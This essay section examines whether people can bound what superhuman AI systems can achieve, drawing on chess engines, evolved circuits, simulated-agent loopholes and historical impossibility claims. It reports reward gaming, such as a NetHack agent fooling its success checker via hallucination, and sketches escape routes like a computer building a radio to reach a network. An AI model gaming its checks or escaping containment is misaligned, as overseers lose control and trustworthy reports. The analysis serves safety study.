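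They then kept a concept only if it contained something that appeared in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if another AI system that lacked the concept improved after learning it. They turned these concepts into chess puzzles, with AlphaZero's choice as the correct answer.

Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They first solved a set of puzzles unaided. They then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and some of the continuations it had calculated, and finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The paper gives their scores without saying which player is which:

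| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, from a combined 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, but the tests were small. Three players had 12 puzzles in each test. The fourth had 16 and solved just one more in the final test than in the first. The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's help, and the puzzles in the final test may have been easier or harder than those in the first.

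One position shows what a grandmaster could learn from a few lines of play. AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to attack a knight. In its analysis, Black drives the bishop away with a pawn, and the bishop retreats to a square it could have reached at once. The grandmaster moved the bishop there directly. But in one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which works only because the pawn's advance has weakened the black king's defence. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the detour "clever" and explained how the pawn's advance helped White. The analysis included no verbal explanation, but the estimate h(s) rose once the grandmaster had the missing calculation.

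The attempt to teach another concept failed. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first test but rejected its move in the later one because the opponent could keep an extra pawn. AlphaZero gave more weight to space and active pieces. Schut and colleagues also noticed that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one, which counted as wrong. They suggest that the players may have fallen back on familiar habits despite what they had learned.

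The paper concludes that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "not beyond human grasp". That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment tested only a few concepts, which the researchers had selected for being teachable. The experiment shows that some of what AlphaZero knows can be taught to some of the best players in the world, but not how much. Dharna and colleagues point out that some models can now explain their reasoning in English, which is help these grandmasters did not have.

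### How much skill can overcome

A game's value is its result under perfect play, but people make mistakes. Chess players use odds games, in which the stronger side starts without one of its pieces, to test how far a superhuman player can exploit those mistakes. A player with an extra rook can almost certainly win by playing perfectly, although chess is too large for anyone to have proved this. So a program that wins without one of its rooks has led its human opponent into enough mistakes to lose that advantage.

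The most extensive results come from versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its developers trained special networks for odds games, which made a large difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that Komodo Dragon, an earlier program, had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters at knight odds. A specialised Leela network then won 14, drew 2 and lost 2 against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match with 15 minutes per player and 10 extra seconds per move.

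Larry Kaufman reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, won the first game, drew two and lost thirteen when he took the same odds against Leela with 3 minutes per game plus 2 seconds per move. Other players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4 per cent against that version of Leela, without a win in 80 games. Nakamura expected an extra rook to help much more than an extra knight, but Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that he lost the rook match too. He drew a match in which he started with an extra queen and played at an even faster speed.

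Slower games favour the human. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that Awonder Liang, another grandmaster, lost six games and drew four at knight odds with 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move, but won one and drew three of the other games in his match. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin then played eight games at classical speed, which gives players hours to think. He led 4–3 before the last game, so he could no longer lose the match (Blass, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, 2025).

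The largest classical test at rook odds took place in November 2025, when players at a Jerusalem club competed for prize money with 90 minutes each and 30 extra seconds per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives the results and compares them with Leela's fast games against elite grandmasters. In a March 2026 contest, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. Of the grandmasters and other strong players who tried it, only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead of Leela. In the table, a win counts as one point and a draw as half.

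| Leela's handicap | Minutes + seconds per move | Opponent | Leela's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 + 2 | Nakamura | 14 of 16 |
| Knight | 15 + 10 | Lenderman | 15 of 18 |
| Knight | classical | Benjamin, first seven games | 3 of 7 |
| Rook | 3 + 2 | Nakamura | 9.5 of 14 |
| Rook | mostly 3 + 2 | top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2714 | 44.5 of 59 |
| Rook | 90 + 30 | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | 22 of 31 |
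| Queen for a knight | 3 + 1 | Xiong | 14 of 34 |

Chess ratings put these scores on a common scale. A player rated D points above an opponent should score about

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game. Leela scored 71 per cent in Jerusalem, which corresponds to a lead of 155 points, so it performed like a player rated 2321 who had all the pieces. In the fast games, at the same handicap, it performed like a player rated 2909. The gap of nearly 600 points is mostly a measure of what the humans gained from more time, because Leela played quickly in both cases. Kaufman, who runs the odds programs on his home computers, puts the usual difference between fast and classical play at around 500 points.

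He estimates that, at classical speed, rook odds would make an even game for a player rated about 2400, the level of an international master, and knight odds would do so for a strong grandmaster rated about 2600. The knight estimate is less certain because the Jerusalem event included only two games at knight odds. Even with an extra rook, players had little room for error. Nobody won with an accuracy score below 97 per cent on the website Lichess, which compares a player's moves with an engine's, and some players lost with scores above 90.

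Kaufman says that for decades people thought it obvious that a master with an extra rook would beat any machine at classical chess. They knew all the rules, but their bound was a guess about how reliably masters avoid mistakes, not a proven result. There is now a similar dispute about the best players. In *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, Blass says that Leela's developers expect it eventually to beat top humans at classical speed while giving rook odds, whereas he believes most chess players think an engine could not win even at knight odds. He guesses that the limit is between two pawns and a knight. He adds that if the best humans ever scored only half the points at some handicap, they would learn from the games and do better in a rematch. Xiong's victory gives this some support, since he said that many earlier games against the queen-odds version had helped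 him.

These handicaps can't be converted into an amount of money, time or manpower that a superhuman system could do without in another contest. The humans played alone, against the clock and without computers. With advice from an ordinary chess engine, they would almost certainly have won nearly every game at rook odds. Leela had networks trained for playing with missing pieces, and its odds versions had played more than a million games by December 2025, whereas a system in an unfamiliar contest might have no comparable practice. In chess, one mistake can also wipe out a large lead. A competent opponent at noughts and crosses won't make a mistake that a more skilled player could exploit, so the disadvantage that skill can overcome varies enormously even among board games. Outside games, the stronger side might also have options that no rule book lists, and then nobody could say in advance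 how large an advantage would be equivalent to a rook.

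## Problems whose rules are only partly known

Outside board games, people seldom have a complete list of the options or a complete account of what each one leads to. Arbital calls a domain rich, relative to human intelligence, when it meets two conditions:

1. The set of strategies is too large and irregular for people to search it for all the best ones.
2. What people know of the domain's workings does not easily let them rule out a given event or show that a given goal is out of reach.

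A problem can be too large to search and still be easy to bound. Nobody could try all 10⁴⁰ combinations of a lock with 40 dials, but anyone can work out that a thief with a million guesses has almost no chance of opening it. Only some limits are easy to establish in chess. People can tell from the rules that a light-squared bishop will never reach a dark square, but they can't rule out a forced win for White.

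Arbital sketches an ordering of domains from least to most rich: noughts and crosses as an abstract game, abstract chess, abstract Go, noughts and crosses in the real world, the human brain, the Internet, and the real world as a whole. Real-world noughts and crosses ranks above abstract Go, even though the game has far fewer positions, because it includes things outside the board, such as the players, the pen and the room. The ordering is odd in places. For example, a real game against a person already includes a human brain, yet Arbital ranks the brain higher than the game.

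### Chess in a real room

Arbital lists ways a player could win a game of chess in the real world. The mildest is to play a legal move that is especially likely to fool a particular opponent, given how her mind works. The value of that move depends on facts about her that the rules of chess don't cover.

Other items add options that no rule book lists. The player could annoy the opponent, bribe her with candy or a promise to let her win later games, drug her, or switch the pieces when she isn't looking. He could also bribe the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that she appears to have cheated. In the most far-fetched item, a computer makes some badly designed circuits behave as a radio, gets onto a wireless network and builds a smarter agent, which rearranges the universe to look as if the computer had won. Finally, the player might get what he wanted from winning, such as the prize money,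 another way.

Even the proven drawing strategy in checkers is no defence against an opponent who removes two pieces while the player fetches a coffee.

Options outside a game's formal rules, such as bribing the referee, matter only to a player who can find them and carry them out. Deep Blue played Kasparov in a real room, where such options existed, but its search covered only moves on the board, so it could not have found them.

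### How a missing effect breaks a bound

When people prove an upper bound, they prove it about a model of the domain. Let S′ be the set of strategies in their model and v′(s) the value the model predicts for a strategy s. They prove that

v′(s) ≤ b for every s in S′,

but what they need is

v(s) ≤ b for every s in S.

The second statement can be false even though the first is true, because S may contain a strategy that is missing from S′, or the real value v(s) of a strategy in both may be higher than v′(s).

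A lock with four dials of ten digits each has 10,000 combinations. Its owner assumes that the only response it gives is to open or stay shut. On that assumption, a thief with time for 100 tries has at most a 1 per cent chance of opening it, whatever order he tries them in. But the lock is worn, and each dial clicks faintly when it reaches the right digit. A thief who listens needs at most ten positions per dial, or 40 in all, so he is certain to succeed. The owner's arithmetic was right, and the thief only turned the dials, as the owner expected. The bound was too low by a factor of 100 because the owner's model left out the click. A thief with bolt cutters would also break the bound, but by using an option that the model left out.

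If the owner knew that no options were missing and that the effects he had ignored added at most ε to the value of any strategy, he could correct the bound to v(s) ≤ b + ε. This ε has to cover the strategy that gains most from the ignored effects, which ordinary testing may never find. If one strategy in a million exploits these effects, an inspector who tries a thousand at random has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one. A search that keeps whatever works best and builds on it has a much better chance, because it favours strategies that do better than the model predicts.

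### Thompson's chip

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran a search of this kind on a physical chip (*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, 1996). The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small cells whose functions and connections a computer can set by writing bits into the chip's memory. Thompson used a corner of 100 cells. A string of 1,800 bits specified each design, so there were 2¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁵⁴², possible designs.

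The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson allowed no clock or external timing components, either of which would have made this easy. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, but the circuit had to compare periods about 100,000 times as long. Thompson reports that many people thought this would be impossible.

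He used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection:

1. Generate 50 random designs.
2. Load each design onto the real chip, feed it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and score it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones.
3. Copy the best design unchanged into the next generation. Make the other 49 by recombining parents, favouring those with high scores, and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each.
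4. Repeat from step 2.

The search ran for 5,000 generations over two to three weeks. Each test took five seconds, so the search made about 250,000 tests, a tiny share of the possible designs. The best design in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 2,800 the only remaining defect was some rapid flickering, and the last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100.

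Each cell is a group of transistors whose voltages vary continuously. Engineers who design digital circuits treat its output as 0 or 1, but it behaves like a logic gate only if they avoid many of the possible ways of connecting it. The genetic algorithm did not have to avoid these, because the score depended only on the voltage at the circuit's output. Thompson writes that some of the intermediate waveforms "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer".

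To find which cells the circuit needed, he fixed cells at constant values and left them fixed if performance did not suffer. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed their values. He suggested that they might be affecting their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears in a circuit diagram.

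Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell then tried to find out how the circuit kept time. They found that when the input went high, the whole circuit settled within about 20 nanoseconds and stayed still until the input fell again, up to half a millisecond later. Within 200 nanoseconds of the fall, the output was correct for the length of the pulse that had just ended, although they could detect no activity in the circuit while it was settled. They ruled out heating and stray signals circulating in the loops. By 1999 they could explain how the later stages of the circuit turned a small initial difference into a steady output, but they could not identify the source of that difference. Three years later, Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* still described the source only as "possibly parasitic capacitance", meaning that parts of the chip store a little electric charge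 although nobody designed them to. The search had taken less than a month, but about six years later researchers still could not fully explain the circuit it had produced.

Thompson and Layzell also simulated the finished circuit and built a copy from separate chips, but neither version worked. So an engineer who had simulated the design carefully beforehand would have predicted that it would fail. In the notation used earlier, h(s) was low and v(s) was high, even for experts with good tools. The chip is therefore a real case of a working solution that experts would not have recognized in advance, and the genetic algorithm that produced it had no built-in knowledge of physics. Repeated trials on the real chip replaced the extra knowledge that, according to Arbital, a strongly uncontainable agent would have.

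The experts who doubted that the task was possible had not proved a bound, so the chip showed only that their judgement was wrong. It was also somewhat fragile. The circuit worked perfectly across the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but it made errors when Thompson warmed it with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the design onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, although another design from the final generation came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there. A strategy that relies on effects nobody has modelled may stop working when those effects change.

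Other researchers have since run similar experiments. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021) reports circuits evolved on a gate array without a clock, and *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* reports a new tone discriminator on a modern chip. The result was therefore not limited to one device from the 1990s, though a new discriminator might keep time differently.

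### An accidental radio

Layzell built a board on which a computer could connect transistors in any arrangement through programmable switches. He then used a genetic algorithm to look for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, in this case at 25,000 cycles per second. Oscillators normally use a capacitor to set their timing, but Layzell supplied ten transistors and no capacitors.

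Ten of his 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Bird and Layzell report that it was difficult to work out exactly how these circuits functioned. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. A simulation that included all the parasitic capacitance they expected to find in the circuit did not oscillate.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Layzell had found that a working oscillator was extremely unlikely to arise by chance, so he also rewarded the strength of the output signal, even if it was only noise. On an oscilloscope, these circuits showed a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. These radio signals stayed steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The circuit board's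 copper tracks acted as an aerial, connected to an open switch with a very high electrical resistance. If someone held a hand near one of the circuits, its output voltage rose. Bird and Layzell do not say how long it took to identify the radio signals.

Other circuits depended on equipment in the laboratory. One worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because the instrument gave it a path to earth. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

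The radio is weaker evidence than Thompson's chip about what a search can achieve, because Thompson's circuit did what he wanted, whereas the radio scored well but would have been useless as an oscillator. The radio shows that these parts can be arranged to score well without oscillating, but it is no evidence against a limit on how good an oscillator they can make. It may be more troubling for safety, though, because a circuit with no intended receiver had begun to respond to computers elsewhere in the room.

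Ordinary computers have a similar weakness. Programmers assume that reading one part of memory doesn't change the rest, but repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows (Yağlıkçı, Tuğrul and colleagues, 2024, *Spatial Variation-Aware Read Disturbance Defenses*).

### Loopholes in simulated worlds

Bird and Layzell argue that a search inside a simulation could not have invented the radio. The programmer has to decide beforehand which outside influences to include, and nobody simulating an oscillator would have thought to include the computer on the next desk. This suggests that people could keep a domain narrow by letting the system search only in a world they have written themselves, although programmers don't always know everything their code allows.

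In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues published a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the people who built or studied them. The researchers involved supplied 16 of the accounts, and the others come from interviews, papers and other public sources. Several of the 26 concern constraints that the designers had thought were firm.

In a simulated game of hide-and-seek from 2020, two teams of learning agents could move blocks, ramps and walls. At first the playing area had no edges, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. The hiders then found that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle passed through the enclosing wall, so the seekers could no longer use it. The seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, which was possible because the simulator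 let agents apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground.

In 2024, another group wanted a simulated humanoid robot to find as many ways of moving as possible, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They thought zero contact was impossible because a walker has to put its feet down. But they had removed the usual rule that ends a trial when the robot's body drops too low. The robot fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, so its feet hardly ever touched the ground. The researchers' limit was reasonable for robots that stay upright, but without that rule, the robot no longer had to stay upright.

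The third case comes from NetHack, a computer game set in a dungeon full of monsters. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. Earlier methods had often failed at it. A new agent passed the success check in 40 per cent of its attempts, but it did so by staying on the first level and killing and eating a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. During a hallucination, every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance at random. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it. Algorithms previously tried in this environment had not found the trick. The researchers suspected that their agent found it because it explored the game more thoroughly and came across rarer parts of the rules. If so, the earlier algorithms' failure to find a loophole was poor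 evidence that there wasn't one.

These simulators were computer programs, so their rules were fully specified, like the rules of chess. A bound proved from the code would have held, but the designers relied on their own, simpler idea of what the code did.

The collection can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because Dharna and colleagues chose the accounts for being surprising, and nobody knows how many experiments went as expected. Twenty-six surprises would be a rate of 2.6 per cent if there were a thousand experiments and 0.0026 per cent if there were a million.

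### The one-in-three claim

Arbital asserts that almost all real-world domains are rich, or might be for all that people know. Because "almost all" and "might be" are vague, the article restates the claim as a working rule. Under this rule, people should assign at least a 1/3 probability that any given superintelligence is cognitively uncontainable if its options are more complicated than those of a provability oracle, which only handles questions about what can be proved in standard set theory.

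The rule is based on the argument that real things interact with many other real things, so an agent's actions will have effects that its designers did not list. The evolved circuits support this, since even a crude search found some of those effects. But neither the argument nor the examples give the fraction 1/3, which Arbital chose to make a vague statement definite and does not support with a survey or calculation.

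The rule also concerns plain rather than strong uncontainability. A figure of 1/3 is modest for the plain kind, since every superhuman chess program is already uncontainable within chess, and a superintelligence acting in the wider world would very probably be uncontainable there. The rule does not imply a 1/3 chance that any given upper bound is false, because a bound can hold even for a system whose moves nobody can foresee.

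The exact probability barely affects some decisions. Suppose a precaution costs c and would prevent a loss L that otherwise happens with probability p. The precaution is worth taking if pL is greater than c. If the loss is a thousand times the cost, any probability above 0.1 per cent justifies the precaution, so 1/30 and 1/3 lead to the same decision. In line with this reasoning, Arbital recommends being conservative about which domains count as narrow and flagging every point at which a safety argument assumes that the system's options are limited.

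Forecasting what a system will do requires a measured probability, which anecdotes gathered after a search can't provide. Researchers could get one by asking engineers to state their bounds before the search begins and then counting how many the search breaks.

### Effects that nobody can use

The main objection to Arbital's argument is that a real effect can still be useless to the agent. For example, according to Arbital's own notes, throwing a pebble on Earth changes the pebble's gravitational pull on the Moon, but an AI probably couldn't isolate any part of this effect that it could control.

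A rough calculation supports the doubt. Suppose the agent moves a 100-gram pebble ten metres closer to the Moon and leaves it there for a year. If nothing else changed, the extra pull would shift the Moon by about 10⁻²¹ metres, less than a millionth of the width of a proton. But the Earth recoils slightly when the pebble moves, which cancels nearly all of this shift. Every tide, landslide and passing lorry also disturbs the Moon, and the agent would have to predict all of them to know the pebble's effect.

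For a missing effect to break an upper bound, then, it is not enough that the effect exists:

- it must be able to raise the value of some strategy by more than the bound's margin for error;
- the agent must have an option that influences it;
- the agent must be able to find that option, either by knowing how the effect works or by trying things and seeing what happens.

The evolved circuits show how much can depend on the last of these. Thompson's earlier experiments failed when his scoring recorded only whether the output voltage was above or below a threshold. Small improvements didn't affect the score, so the genetic algorithm couldn't select for them. It succeeded once he used a score that varied gradually with the average voltage, although the transistors' physical properties were the same.

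This reply is limited because the failure of a blind search does not show that an effect is unusable. A more intelligent system might work out from theory what a genetic algorithm can find only by small steps. A weak effect can also change the result a lot. Whatever kept time in Thompson's chip was too slight for anyone to detect directly, but the rest of the circuit amplified it into a difference of 5 volts. In the repaired bound, ε therefore has to limit the change in the result rather than the size of the effect that causes it.

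The second part of the objection is that people know some domains well enough to rule out outcomes despite gaps in their knowledge. Chemists don't need to examine every chemical recipe to say that none will turn lead into gold. People can draw conclusions like this even about an unexplained device. Thompson and Layzell never found out what kept time in the chip, but they established that the whole circuit returned to the same stable logic state during every high half of the input wave. They concluded that a fault was very unlikely to build up over long use.

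Thompson's task also has a limit that applies to all 10⁵⁴² designs. If both tones start with the voltage high, the two inputs are identical until the faster one first drops, after a twentieth of a millisecond. So no circuit that starts in the same state each time can reliably respond to them differently before then, even if it exploits undiscovered physical effects. The only assumption about the equipment is that the circuit gets all its information about the tone from the input wire. But Thompson's tone generator sat on the same card as the chip, and Layzell's circuits picked up signals from computers they had no connection to. An engineer relying on this limit would first have to make sure that no other signal from the generator was reaching the circuit.

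## The air conditioner and other historical analogies

Engineers who knew a great deal about electronics would have rejected Thompson's circuit. The householder in Yudkowsky's air conditioner story is worse off, because he doesn't know most of the physics. In other tellings, he lives in the 10th century and suggests building the house somewhere cooler. He might also think of shade. These ideas and his river water either keep heat out or bring in something already cold. An air conditioner moves heat from a cool room to a hotter street, and he has never seen anything do that.

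### The facts behind the sketch

An air conditioner pumps a fluid called a refrigerant around a closed loop of pipe. The figures in this table are typical for R-134a, a refrigerant used in many cars.

| Step | What happens | What the householder doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporation, indoors | At about 3.5 times atmospheric pressure, the liquid boils at 5 °C and takes heat from the room | Pressure changes the temperature at which a liquid boils, and boiling absorbs a lot of heat |
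| Compression | A motor drives a pump that squeezes the vapour until it is hotter than the air outside | Squeezing a gas heats it, and electricity can turn a motor |
| Condensation, outdoors | At about 11.5 times atmospheric pressure, the vapour turns back into liquid at 45 °C | A condensing vapour gives back the heat it absorbed in boiling |
| Expansion | The liquid passes through a narrow valve, its pressure drops and it cools to 5 °C | A sudden fall in pressure makes some of the liquid boil, which cools the rest |

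A kilogram of R-134a absorbs about 195 kilojoules as it boils at 5 °C, enough to cool 16 cubic metres of air by ten degrees.

Some of these facts are much closer to the householder's experience than others. He probably knows that a wet jar keeps water cool, so he would not be surprised that evaporation cools things. He could also use a watermill instead of electricity, because a mill delivers a few kilowatts and an air conditioner for one room needs about one. But the jar has to be refilled, and to see how a machine could reuse the same fluid, he would have to know that the fluid can boil in a cool room if its pressure is lowered and condense in a hot street if its pressure is raised. The chemist Joseph Black measured the heat absorbed in boiling in the 1760s, and the inventor Jacob Perkins patented a cooling machine of this type in 1834.

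The sketch alone gives the householder no reason to expect cold air. If somebody also tells him the facts in the table, he has to decide whether to believe them. He could test at least one, since air squeezed quickly in a closed cylinder gets hot enough to light tinder. He could then understand why the machine might cool the room, but to work out by how much, he would need numbers such as how much heat each kilogram carries and how much leaks in through the walls. Without them, he would expect some cooling instead of none, but would have little reason to guess 15 degrees rather than 1.

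He could get the figure from a running machine without knowing any physics, but he still couldn't tell whether a larger one would cool the room by 50 degrees.

It is uncertain how much a clever person could work out by studying the machine. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke thought that Archimedes, Leonardo da Vinci, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin would all understand a diesel engine if someone showed them one, but that a television set, a computer or a nuclear reactor would baffle them. But a diesel engine ignites its fuel by compressing air until it is hot, and one of the facts the householder lacks is that compressing air heats it. Either Clarke overestimated Archimedes, or people learn much more from handling a machine than from looking at a sketch of it.

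### The argument from past eras

People who expect superhuman systems to be strongly uncontainable generalise from this story. People in the 10th century could not have said what people in the 20th would be unable to do, although both had the same kind of brain. Later generations also kept discovering laws that earlier ones had not suspected. Those who make this argument doubt that ours is the first generation to know the true laws. If it isn't, the limits we derive from the laws we know may be as wrong as those of earlier generations.

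This is a good reason to think that some of our beliefs about what is impossible are false, but a much weaker reason to doubt any particular one. Suppose people in some era state 1,000 limits, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Historians would find around ten mistakes in every such era, yet someone who relied on a single limit would have a 99 per cent chance of being right. So the argument depends on how often people have been right when they said that something could not be done, and on which kinds of limit failed.

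### Failures of nerve and of imagination

Clarke's chapter "The Failure of Nerve" is about people who have all the relevant facts but can't see the conclusion they point to. He contrasts this with a failure of imagination, in which people reason correctly from the known facts but don't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. The air conditioner example resembles a failure of imagination, whereas a failure of nerve is more like misjudging a chess position despite knowing all the rules.

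One of Clarke's examples is the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell (not the magazine editor who turned down Vinge's story), who calculated in 1941 that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the true figure at roughly one ton. Campbell's arithmetic was correct, but he assumed a wasteful path and an acceleration so low that the rocket burned most of its fuel working against gravity near the ground. In the notation used earlier, he calculated v(s) for one bad strategy and treated it as a limit on every strategy in S.

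Simon Newcomb, a celebrated American astronomer, made a similar mistake about flight. Newcomb, in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), reasoned as follows:

1. If a builder doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight increases eightfold.
2. The area of its wings increases only fourfold.
3. Each square metre of wing must therefore carry twice the weight.
4. So the smallest machines are the easiest to get off the ground, and the first successful one will carry nothing heavier than an insect.

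Newcomb concluded that carrying even one man through the air would require a new metal or a new force. He returned to the subject in an article that Today in Science History dates to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. In the article, reprinted in his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, he claimed to have demonstrated that "no possible combination of known substances", machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air.

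The first three steps are right. But lift grows with the square of the speed, so the larger machine can support itself by flying √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. Newcomb knew that speed helps, since the same article says that a flat surface ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet per second. At the higher speed, the larger machine needs roughly 8 × 1.4 ≈ 11 times the power from an engine about eight times as heavy, so size eventually becomes a problem. Newcomb never calculated at what size this happens, and nothing in his argument shows that the limit is below the weight of a man. After Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a designer could change the model, Newcomb also accepted that his law compared only machines built on the same model. The rest of his case was a list of problems nobody had solved yet, such as how the pilot would land.

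Newcomb allowed that flight might become possible through a new discovery, such as a substance a hundred times as strong as steel or a way to reverse gravity. But his limit failed for materials and engines that people already had, where he was most confident in it.

Clarke's clearest example of a failure of imagination is the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people would never know the chemical composition of the stars. Each chemical element emits and absorbs its own set of wavelengths, so starlight already contained the information. Comte did not know this, just as the owner of the worn lock did not know that its dials clicked. Within fifty years of Comte's death, most astronomers were studying the physics of the stars.

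### Was Rutherford wrong?

Clarke also criticizes Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus. In September 1933 Rutherford told a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, quotes more of the *Times* report on his remarks and finds this one perfectly reasonable in context. Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms. A proton that hits a nucleus can release far more energy than it carried, but most protons miss. If each hit released 30 times the proton's energy, more than one proton in 30 would have to hit for the beam to produce a net gain, and the real fraction was far smaller.

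So the limit was correct for proton beams, but overseas newspapers reported it without that condition. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), under the words "A theory exploded", reported that experiments had proved that hopes of releasing the atom's energy were moonshine.

Physicists later overcame the limit by using a chain reaction instead of a beam. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each split leads to two more, then after 80 rounds there are about 10²⁴ splits, enough to split every nucleus in half a kilogram of uranium. Researchers announced the splitting of uranium in 1939, two years after Rutherford died.

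Rutherford may not have believed the broader claim himself. Backreaction cites the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy and played down the prospect because he feared a new weapon. As early as 1916, according to the New Statesman (2025), he said he hoped nobody would discover a method until people lived at peace with their neighbours. The moonshine remark annoyed the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of a neutron chain reaction later in 1933 and so had the outline of the solution before anyone knew which element would work. The historian Spencer Weart says that by 1939 Szilard had been concentrating on the problem for over five years, and that no one else had.

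In a better example, Clarke imagines telling a physicist of about 1890 that two pieces of uranium-235, brought together suddenly, will release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal. The physicist replies that energy must come from somewhere, and that no chemical reaction, spring or flywheel could supply so much. Clarke invented the conversation, but the reply is fair to the physics of the time. A professional scientist could have rejected an accurate description of the device only 55 years before it worked. The physicist was right that energy cannot come from nothing, but he was wrong about the device because he did not know all the places where energy can be stored.

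### Limits that have held

In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines or solutions to three ancient geometrical problems: squaring the circle, trisecting an angle and doubling a cube, each with ruler and compasses. Mathematicians proved in the next century that the three constructions are impossible, and nobody has built a perpetual motion machine.

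The history of transmutation shows how much the wording of a limit matters. Someone in 1850 would have been right to say that no chemical reaction could turn one element into another, because chemical reactions rearrange electrons and leave the nucleus unchanged. Extending that claim to every process would have been a mistake, as Rutherford showed in 1919 when he broke up nitrogen nuclei.

People have cited repeated failure as evidence both for limits that held and for limits that didn't. When the Academy rejected perpetual motion in 1775, it relied heavily on the fact that people kept trying and failing, as the general law of energy conservation was still some seventy years away. Newcomb used the same kind of evidence against flight, and even suggested that flight might be impossible, like squaring the circle. Physicists later found a property of every possible engine that rules out perpetual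 motion, but nobody found a property that ruled out aeroplanes.

### How collections of errors mislead

Clarke generalized from his examples to the law that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. His examples cannot support "very probably", because he chose cases in which the scientist was wrong.

Suppose experts declare 1,000 things impossible and are wrong about 50 of them. Mistakes make good stories, so later writers retell half of them, but only one in 200 of the correct verdicts. About 30 verdicts get retold, and 25 of those are mistakes. A reader would conclude that experts are wrong five times out of six, when the true rate is one in 20.

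Newcomb's articles contain other verdicts besides the one Clarke quotes, and their record is mixed. Newcomb ridiculed a scheme, paid for by Congress, to make rain in Texas by setting off dynamite in the sky. He also dismissed a plan to make a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin, hollow container, since no known substance would withstand the pressure. The explosions were indeed a poor way to make rain, and nobody has produced a practical balloon of that kind. But he was wrong again when he doubted that anyone would fly from Boston to New York more quickly or cheaply than the train could take them.

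People who collect historical analogies can also choose which experts to cite. The 19th-century Scientific American article *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* reports that many scientific writers had answered with an emphatic no, but that the belief in human flight had always had supporters "among the learned and the unlearned".

People who expect great things aren't reliably right either. In a magazine article from around 1970, Clarke predicted ultra-intelligent machines, probably by 2001, and suggested that breeders could develop an animal servant, perhaps from the chimpanzee, in a few decades. He was much closer with a home console that would call up any newspaper in the world, though he expected it within ten years. Overestimates like these show that bold predictions need evidence about the particular case, but they don't refute any upper bound.

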